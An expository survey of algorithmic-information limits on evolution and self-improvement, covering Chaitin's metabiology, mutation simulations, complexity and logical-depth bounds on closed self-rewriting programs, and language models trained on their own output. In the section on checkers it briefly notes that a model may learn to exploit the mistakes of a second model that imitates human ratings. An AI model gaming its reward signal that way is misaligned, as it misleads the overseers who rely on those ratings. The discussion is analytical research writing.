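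A system is adapted at a given time if a short program can turn its state into a description of its environment. The main theorem is that in a system with strong open-ended evolution, no program can compute the sequence of times at which the system is adapted. If one could, a program of fixed length could take any number i, find the i-th adaptation time, run the system until then and output its state. Infinitely many values of i are as patternless as coin tosses, so for those values all the structure in the state comes from the fixed program. Sophistication would then be almost constant across infinitely many adapted states, which contradicts strong open-ended evolution. The same reasoning shows that any algorithm can identify only finitely many of the adaptation times.

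The theorem limits a program's ability to predict which states will be adapted, but a program could still simulate the system step by step. However, the example Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give is a version of Chaitin's model, which is not computable. They don't show that any computable system meets their strong definition.

### Simulations with algorithmic mutations

Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2017), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, built a computable model related to Chaitin's. Each organism is an 8-by-8 table of bits that records which of eight points are linked. It must match a target table, and its fitness depends on how many bits are wrong. In the main runs, a mutation can change up to two bits.

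With uniform mutations, all allowed changes are equally likely. With algorithmic mutations, a change has probability proportional to 2^(−C), where C estimates the complexity of the resulting table. The estimate relies on a record of how often small Turing machines produce each small pattern. The researchers declared a line extinct if it went 2,500 draws without improving. The results below are averages over 100 random starting tables:

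| Target network | Estimated complexity | Draws, uniform | Draws, algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (all points linked) | 24 bits | 1,828 | 68 |
| Grid | 84 bits | 1,799 | 820 |
| Star | 105 bits | 1,812 | 1,027 |

The speedup was about 27-fold for the simplest target and less than twofold for the star. On random targets, algorithmic mutations were usually slower than uniform ones, since a bias that speeds up the search for some targets usually slows it for others. The simulations therefore don't test Chaitin's theorem. His organisms approach Ω, which is as random as a number can be, and they do so quickly only because the oracle allows short mutations to improve them.

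Whether the bias would help real organisms depends on how regular their structures are. The one biological target was the ERBB network, a set of interacting proteins involved in cell division and cancer. With one-bit mutations, uniform search needed 1,223 draws on average and algorithmic search 1,722. The researchers then picked a random 4 by 4 block before each mutation and applied the bias only within that block, which reduced the average to 979. They argue that local mutations suit biology because organisms consist of modules. This is plausible, but they reported the improvement on the same network where the original method had been slower than uniform search, so other networks would be a better test. On four kinds of network that grew by fixed rules, search was fastest with the original bias and second fastest with the local one.

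The bias also makes regular patterns hard to lose, including harmful ones. When the same one-bit mutation could recur, 45 of 100 algorithmic runs towards the grid went extinct, compared with none of the uniform runs. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues suggest that persistent patterns might help explain both bursts of diversity and mass extinctions. This is speculative, because a simulated extinction depends on a cut-off the researchers chose, and the model has no climate, rivals or food.

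The counts also leave out the work of calculating the probabilities. One series of runs with 16 by 16 tables took more than 12 days on a single processor core. The researchers reply that nature would not need this calculation, because the distribution would arise from physical processes that already behave like computations.

### Kampis's claim

Chaitin's organisms change within a fixed space that contains all programs from the start. In *Self-Modifying Systems in Biology and Cognitive Science* (1991), George Kampis argued that living systems have no such space. A computation moves among states that its description already allows, whereas molecules combine into new components with properties that nobody had listed, and these components help to make others. Kampis concluded that no fixed algorithm can capture such a system, because the system changes the variables needed to model it.

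For example, feathers probably kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly. A model of early feathers that recorded only their warmth would have had no variable for lift.

Kampis argued that even a model that included everything that could arise, such as the set of all possible genomes, would still omit some properties. He added that describing a new component takes about as much information as making it, so the model would have no advantage over watching the system itself.

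The simulation argument is a stronger reply. If a fixed, computable rule governs how components combine, an ordinary program can reproduce all the combinations, whether or not its programmer foresaw their properties. Experiments have produced this kind of novelty. In one discussed on the podcast Mindscape, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and collaborators let random pieces of code mutate and interact, and self-replicating programs appeared.

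Neither this nor Kampis's argument settles whether chemistry follows a computable rule. A system can follow a fixed algorithm and still be unpredictable in practice, or even in principle. The theorem about adaptation times describes such a system. Kampis's point about the resources required is also sound, because a library of all genomes as long as the human one would be far too large to search.

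### Biologists' objections

*Metabiology and the Evolutionary Proof* (2013), a mostly friendly review of Chaitin's book *Proving Darwin*, compares his model with research on evolution and artificial life. In biology, an organism's fitness concerns how many offspring it leaves compared with others. Chaitin's organism has no offspring and no rivals, and its fitness measures only what he calls creativity. The review also criticizes the book for never stating its theorems explicitly, though the 2010 paper does. A reader might conclude that metabiology merely restates results from population genetics and from Avida, a system in which small programs mutate and compete.

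The same review finds no natural mechanism for the oracle. Death removes organisms that don't work, but it acts like a time limit rather than an oracle, because an embryo that fails to develop dies after a finite time. Abrahão's version is therefore closer to biology than Chaitin's, and the review suggests looking in that direction.

Chaitin accepts much of the criticism. In *An Algorithmic God* (2015), he calls metabiology an embryonic theory and admits that its mutations are "a far cry" from the small changes that molecular biologists observe in DNA. In 2010 he had pointed out that some real mutations are fairly powerful, such as copying an entire gene. He also compared the step from single cells to multicellular life to turning a main program into a subroutine. But M_k is nothing like copying a gene, because it runs the whole organism and adds up a list of halting programs.

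Simple mutations may produce a similar bias without this machinery. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues argue in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* that random mutations are more likely to produce forms with short descriptions, because development decodes the genes much as a computer runs a program. Symmetric structures need less information, so they appear more often for selection to act on. The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* uses mutations that change one entry at a time in a simple rule for growing patterns. It starts from a rule whose patterns die at once, keeps any change that doesn't shorten the pattern's lifetime, unless the lifetime becomes infinite, and reaches rules with long-lived patterns. Searching for long but finite lifetimes closely resembles the Busy Beaver problem, but Chaitin's proof of the rate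 near N² doesn't carry over, because it needs the mutations M_k.

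## How much a closed self-rewriting program can gain

Chaitin's organisms gain uncomputable knowledge only because an oracle supplies it. A closed system is a deterministic program that receives no input or random bits after it starts, so it has no oracle, and its first version determines every later one. The theorems about closed systems support a much weaker conclusion than the one some writers have drawn from this, which is that such a program can't improve itself at all.

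### The complexity bound

Let p₀ be the initial program, including any data stored with it, and let p_t be the program after t rewrites. Then

K(p_t) ≤ K(p₀) + K(t) + c,

where the constant c doesn't depend on p₀ or t. To prove this, we write a program that outputs p_t. It consists of the shortest program for p₀, the shortest program for t, and a fixed routine that runs p₀, counts its rewrites and prints the text that results from the t-th. K here counts only programs that mark their own end, so the routine can tell where each part stops.

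The number of rewrites, t, adds very few bits. For example, t = 2^20 has 21 digits in binary. The first digit of any positive binary number is 1, so we can leave it out and write only the other 20. In front of them we put the number of digits, 21, which is 10101 in binary, and in front of that four zeros, which show that 10101 has five digits. The total is 4 + 5 + 20 = 29 bits, and no smaller t needs more. For a trillion rewrites, the total is 50 bits.

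The text of p_t may be gigabytes long if the program has saved many results, but a short program could regenerate all of it. If the original program decides when to stop, the short program doesn't need the bits for t to produce the final version, because it can run the original until it stops. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a simulated evolution that puts 10^44 organisms through a competition and prints the winner. However intricate the winner looks, its complexity is at most that of the tournament's rules, plus a constant.

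A part of a closed system can be more complex than the whole. A very short program can print every 1,000-bit string, but specifying a typical one takes about 1,000 bits. If someone copies one file out of the program's memory, the bound on that file's complexity must include the bits needed to locate it.

### Information about the outside world

As in the discussion of transfer between tasks, we can measure the information that x contains about a target y by

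I(x : y) = K(y) − K(y|x).

Levin proved conservation laws for such quantities in the 1970s. In this notation, processing x with a computable function f can't raise the information about y by more than the complexity of f:

I(f(x) : y) ≤ I(x : y) + K(f) + c.

A program can compute y from x by running f and then the shortest program that computes y from f(x), so K(y|x) is at most K(y|f(x)) + K(f) + c. Subtracting both sides from K(y) gives the law.

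For a closed rewriter, f is the instruction "run for t rewrites", so its complexity is K(t) plus a constant. Suppose a safe's code is chosen by tossing a coin 1,000 times, and p₀ contains no information about it. After 2^20 rewrites, the program contains at most 29 bits of information about the code, plus a constant, and those bits would come from the choice of t. A program could count through all 20-bit strings, one per rewrite, and its text would at some point contain the first 20 bits of the code, but only someone who knew those bits could stop it at the right moment. Random bits don't help much either, since k coin tosses match k bits of the code with probability 2^(−k).

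The complexity bound also limits prediction. By Legg's theorem, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n. If a closed rewriter starts with 10,000 bits, a predictor produced in its first 2^20 rewrites can learn every sequence of complexity up to n only if n is at most 10,029, plus constants.

These are upper limits, and most programs don't come close to them. For example, a similar theorem does not rule out a 500-state Turing machine that solves the halting problem for all machines of up to roughly 500 states, but Yudkowsky would be astonished to find one that solved it for all machines of up to 50 states.

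### Mahoney's model

In June 2008, Mahoney asked in *Is there a model for RSI?* whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Mahoney wanted a simple simulated world whose agents work out for themselves how to become more intelligent. Genetic algorithms didn't qualify, because their agents don't choose the fitness function that determines which of them survive.

By September, Mahoney had written a small self-improving program and a draft definition, which Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, summarises. It goes roughly as follows:

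- A goal is a function that gives every whole number a score.
- A program has that goal if, from some point on, more running time never lowers the score of its output and sooner or later raises it.
- A program improves on another if both have the goal, and it scores higher at some time limit and never falls behind at a longer one.
- A program is recursively self-improving if it can output an improved program, which can output a further improved one, and so on forever.

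This definition is easy to satisfy. Suppose the score of a number is the number itself, and program P_i outputs i × t when it has t steps. On request, P_i prints a copy of itself with i + 1 in place of i. Each program scores higher than the one before it, and the series never ends. But only the number i changes, so the complexity of P_i grows only like log i. Mahoney proved the same limit for every such series, and Yampolskiy takes it to mean that the programs could gain very little knowledge in practice. In this example, a fixed program that outputs t × t scores higher than P_i once t exceeds i.

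Denis objected to this draft on the grounds that code and data do not differ in substance. Denis's example was the recursive program for the Towers of Hanoi, whose stack fills with pending moves as it runs. Someone who regarded the stack as the program would see a program that constantly rewrites itself, but according to Denis, that person is "watching the wrong program". The only real gain from overwriting code is the constant amount of memory that the old code took up.

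Mahoney conceded that, under the draft's definitions, a self-improving program is no different from an ordinary program whose output gets better with more time. Besides ruling out outside information, Mahoney then required that the agents doing the improving know the goal and be able to test their progress. Books on how to write books and computer-aided design of faster computers would count, but evolution and ordinary schooling would not. The first two examples don't fit the ban on outside information very well, because authors learn from readers and chip designers test their chips in the physical world.

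### Does the bound make self-improvement impossible?

Mahoney's list of arguments against self-improvement includes the claims that a Turing machine can't output a machine more complex than itself and that an agent able to reliably produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy turns the second claim into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program R can't solve a problem X. If R rewrites itself and then solves X, the rewriting was part of R's own solution, so R could solve X after all.

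This proof is correct if "can solve" means "would solve eventually, given unlimited time". In that case it repeats the simulation argument, which shows that no series of rewrites enlarges the class of computable functions. The proof fails when there is a deadline. Suppose R needs a month to factor a number of a certain size. It spends a week finding and installing a better algorithm, and from then on it factors such numbers in an hour, so it can meet a one-day deadline that the old version would have missed.

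The argument from complexity also assumes that a more capable program must be more complex, which Yudkowsky rejects. Solving every problem of complexity n requires a complexity of about n, but it doesn't follow that raising a program's complexity lets it solve more problems. Adding random bits raises complexity as fast as possible without making the program more capable. A program that multiplies correctly is also much simpler than one that makes a million arbitrary mistakes, so correcting mistakes can make a program both simpler and better.

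Yudkowsky also doubts that senses would help a closed program with mathematics. With unlimited memory, the program could write out every possible stream of sensory data up to some length, together with its own reaction to each. It would then learn nothing new from seeing a proof written in the sky. Observation would mainly help it work out which possible world it lives in. This argument depends on unlimited computing power, because a real program may need centuries to find a proof that it could read in a second.

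To show how much a closed system might achieve, Yudkowsky imagines a 400-bit program that simulates an enormous universe, in which intelligent life evolves and builds a civilisation across many galaxies. All of that civilisation's science and mathematics has a complexity of 400 bits, plus the bits needed to locate any particular part of it. The civilisation would still find other 400-bit programs too hard to analyse, and Yudkowsky expects that it could never work out the Busy Beaver value for machines with 100 states.

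Most practical improvement is in running time, which K doesn't measure. A program that learns Go by playing against itself has almost the same complexity before its first game as after 10^20 games, because the later version can be specified by the earlier one and the number of games to play. But the trained version can play well immediately. Similarly, a program that starts with the axioms of arithmetic can keep deriving useful theorems for as long as it runs. If someone tosses a coin and hides it, however, no amount of training or deduction will reveal which side is up.

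*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys many other obstacles. Some problems, such as checkers, can be solved completely, after which no further improvement is possible. The survey gives the example of an optimising compiler that compiles itself. It might become 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the second, and after a few more passes it would have nothing left to gain. Small errors might also build up unnoticed from one version to the next, much as mutations do. These are good reasons to expect particular programs to stop improving, but they don't prove that every program must.

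By the recursion theorem, a program can reconstruct its full text from a template and compute with it. The survey's further claim that a program can't model itself, because the model would take up all of its memory, is therefore too strong. However, a program generally can't find out the result of its own computation much sooner than by carrying it out.

### Logical depth

If computation adds almost nothing to K, measuring what it does add requires a different quantity. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed one in 1988 called logical depth. An object is deep if producing it from a concise description takes a long time.

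A program is b-compressible if some program at least b bits shorter prints its text. The logical depth of x at significance level b is the running time of the fastest program for x that is not b-compressible. A million zeros are shallow because a short loop prints them quickly. The results of a million coin tosses are also shallow, because the fastest program for them contains the results themselves and can't be compressed.

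A list could record, for each of a million chess positions, whether White can force a win. A program that contains the whole list prints it quickly, but that program doesn't count when measuring the list's depth, because a much shorter one could compute the list from the rules of chess. The list is deep if every such short program is slow.

Bennett's slow growth law states that no fast and simple process can turn a shallow object into a deep one. Suppose an L-bit program turns x into y in s steps, and x has depth d at level b. Then the depth of y at level b + L + c is at most about d + s. To prove this, we take the fastest program for x that can't be compressed by more than b bits, and run the L-bit program on its output. The combined program produces y in about d + s steps. Because it contains the program for x, it can't be compressed by much more than b + L bits.

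A closed rewriter can therefore gain depth without limit, but no faster than it runs. If it starts shallow, it needs about a year to produce a version that is a year deep. Anyone who copies that version saves a year of computation, although the version is hardly more complex than the original program.

The law gives only an upper limit. A program that spends the year in an empty loop gains no depth, and one that spends it repeatedly scrambling a single number may produce a result that is deep but useless.

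### A search with a perfect guide

Wenyi Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, studied how fast self-improvement could be in a finite set of programs. Each program proposes a successor at random, with its own fixed probabilities, and the successor takes over only if it has a better score. One program is the target, and the score of any other program is the expected number of steps it needs to reach the target.

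Wang's small example has four programs, A, B, C and D, and the target is A. C proposes each program with a probability of 25%, and B proposes A with a probability of 75%. C would need four steps on average to find A by itself. But C can also propose B, which then takes over the search, and this reduces the average to 2⅔ steps.

Wang ran simulations with up to 2^20 programs. The expected number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs. Random guessing among 2^20 programs would take about a million tries on average.

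The search is fast because it uses scores that Wang computed beforehand. Wang notes that computing them took longer than checking every program to find the target. Picking out one program from 2^20 takes 20 bits of information, which the scores already contained. A closed program would have to calculate the scores itself, so it would save no time. Wang suggests scoring programs by their results on design tasks that are easy to check, but leaves open how well the search would work with noisy or biased scores.

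### Language models trained on their own output

A language model can write the text that trains its successor. This process is a closed system if nothing else enters it. Even the random choice of words usually comes from a deterministic generator.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that such a loop contains nothing that makes the next model better. Suppose the current model produces text with distribution Q, and the successor has distribution R. The successor's expected loss is

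H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which training can't change, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if R equals Q. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy.

A model copied from a finite sample of the last model's output tends to be worse. Let q_i be the probability of word i, and measure diversity by V = 1 − Σ q_i², the probability that two randomly chosen words differ. If each model adopts the word frequencies in N words from the last one, each generation multiplies the average V by 1 − 1/N. With two equally likely words and N = 100, V starts at 0.5 and averages about 0.18 after 100 generations. Eventually only one word is left. Real training is more complicated, so this calculation shows one cause of decline but doesn't predict how fast a real model would lose diversity.

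Adding real data can prevent the decline, and the current version of the paper corrects an earlier claim about how much is necessary. The share of real data doesn't have to stay above a fixed minimum. If sampling error is negligible, the original error shrinks toward zero as long as the shares from successive generations add up to infinity. This happens with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which leave a hundredth of the error after 99 generations. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum, and at least half of the error remains forever.

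In an experiment, Zenil and colleagues hid one of 11,250 simple rules for generating bits and showed a learner the first eight bits. The learner then went through 14 rounds, adding one bit to its evidence in each. The table gives the results for 48 hidden rules:

| Source of the new bit | Accuracy on later bits | Rules found |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| True value at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
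| True value where the learner was least certain | 100% | 100% |

All three learners agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so we couldn't tell from this agreement which of them were improving. We would expect the closed learner's result from the conservation law. On average, about 44 of the 11,250 rules fit any given eight bits, and the learner's own predictions contain no information about which of those 44 is the hidden rule. The learners were small search programs, so the experiment illustrates the principle but doesn't measure what happens to language models.

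Zenil and colleagues also tested whether 26 language models predict sequences of digits as a Solomonoff-style average over programs would. One comparison used a simple predictor that looks only at how often each digit has occurred. An average that gives this predictor a weight of 0.10 can never fall more than log₂(1/0.10) = 3.32 bits behind it. On each model's worst 24-digit sequence, the best model fell 4.5 bits behind, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 digits, three models settled at gaps of roughly 7 to 13 bits, while three others kept falling further behind.

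This is evidence against the view that language models come close to Solomonoff induction, but it is limited. An average that gave the simple predictor a smaller weight could fall further behind that predictor and still be a proper average over programs. The test also discarded any probability that the models gave to text other than the three permitted digits, and for one model this was up to 83%. Poor prediction of digit sequences also wouldn't by itself prevent a model from improving.

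Zenil and colleagues claim in their paper's subtitle that self-improvement and the singularity "are not near" without symbolic model synthesis, by which they mean building explicit models, such as programs or equations, and testing them. They defend a narrower thesis, that a model does not get better by matching its own output. They accept that a model can improve by playing a game with fixed rules, timing its own code, or sending proofs to a checker. They also say that two recent AI systems, Fable and Astra, are no longer purely statistical and are therefore better, though still limited, candidates for higher forms of induction.

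### Structure that computation creates

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The rules and the training method have short descriptions, so the trained network's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is small. But the network fills megabytes and plays better than any human. They conclude that K leaves out something important, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing time.

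They therefore fix a time limit T and look for the program P, among those that can calculate probabilities for the data within T, that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program, X is the data, and the expected value is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using P. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can learn. The expected value for that program measures what still looks random to the observer.

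Computation can increase either quantity. A cryptographic generator might turn a random 256-bit seed into a million bits whose complexity is little more than 256 bits plus the length of the generator. But if secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, the output has almost a million bits of randomness and almost no structure for every reasonably fast observer.

Cellular automata can also create structure. A cellular automaton here is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once by a fixed rule based on neighbouring cells. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the row perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, the result looked random and the models learned nothing. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide, and the models kept learning about them throughout training. The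 three rules are equally short to describe and run for the same number of steps, so neither program length nor running time determines how much structure a computation creates.

The learned structure partly replaces computing time. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that could work through the intermediate steps. With little computing power, direct prediction was better, and it required more and more knowledge of the patterns. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned the rule itself, which is much shorter than a list of its patterns.

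High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with either the moves or the final position first. The models that saw the final position first had to learn more structure. They were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than the experiments suggest. The theorem shows only that data exist whose epiplexity grows at least like the logarithm of their length, and it depends on unproved cryptographic assumptions.

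Zenil and colleagues agree that computation can make existing information accessible. In their example, a list of 1,024 places contains a single 1, and specifying its position takes ten bits. The list contains all ten bits, but a learner with time to inspect only half the places gets 5.5 on average. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. AlphaZero improves because the rules of chess determine who won each game, whereas a model that only imitates itself has nothing to separate good output from bad.

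### What a checker or new data adds

A closed system may contain its own checker. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues that an agent in a closed system can master any ability if it has enough computing power, varied enough experience, and feedback that stays in line with what an outside observer wants. His example is a system that writes mathematical statements, tries to prove them, and is rewarded whenever a built-in program accepts a new proof. It saves useful lemmas and might one day prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open in 2024.

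Such a proof might be millions of lines long, but its complexity would be small, because a short program could find it by trying all possible proofs in order and stopping at the first one the checker accepts. The built-in checker therefore doesn't help the system exceed the complexity bound, but the system doesn't need to exceed it to do mathematics. The system uses the checker to decide which of the consequences it has derived are worth keeping.

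Feedback is harder to build in when no formal rule defines success. Schaul considers the usual training methods for language models insufficient for a closed system. A model can predict the next word well without being useful, and human ratings come from outside the system. A second model that imitates the ratings can run inside the system, but the first model may learn to exploit the second model's mistakes. A better test would not eliminate this risk, because no built-in test can correctly judge every possible rewrite.

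A checker outside the system can supply new information. If d stands for all the answers and data that have entered, the complexity bound becomes

K(p_t) ≤ K(p₀) + K(d) + K(t) + c.

A yes-or-no answer adds at most about one bit of information. A program that receives only such answers needs about 1,000 of them to learn the safe's 1,000-bit code. A camera or a library can deliver that many bits in a fraction of a second, but data that the program could have predicted add nothing.

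The choice of questions also affects how much the program learns. In the experiment with hidden rules, the learner that received bits from random positions needed 7.25 rounds on average to find the rule, while the one that asked where it was least certain needed 5.04. About 44 rules were possible at the start, and identifying one of them generally takes at least five or six yes-or-no answers, so the second learner got almost as much from each answer as a single bit can give.
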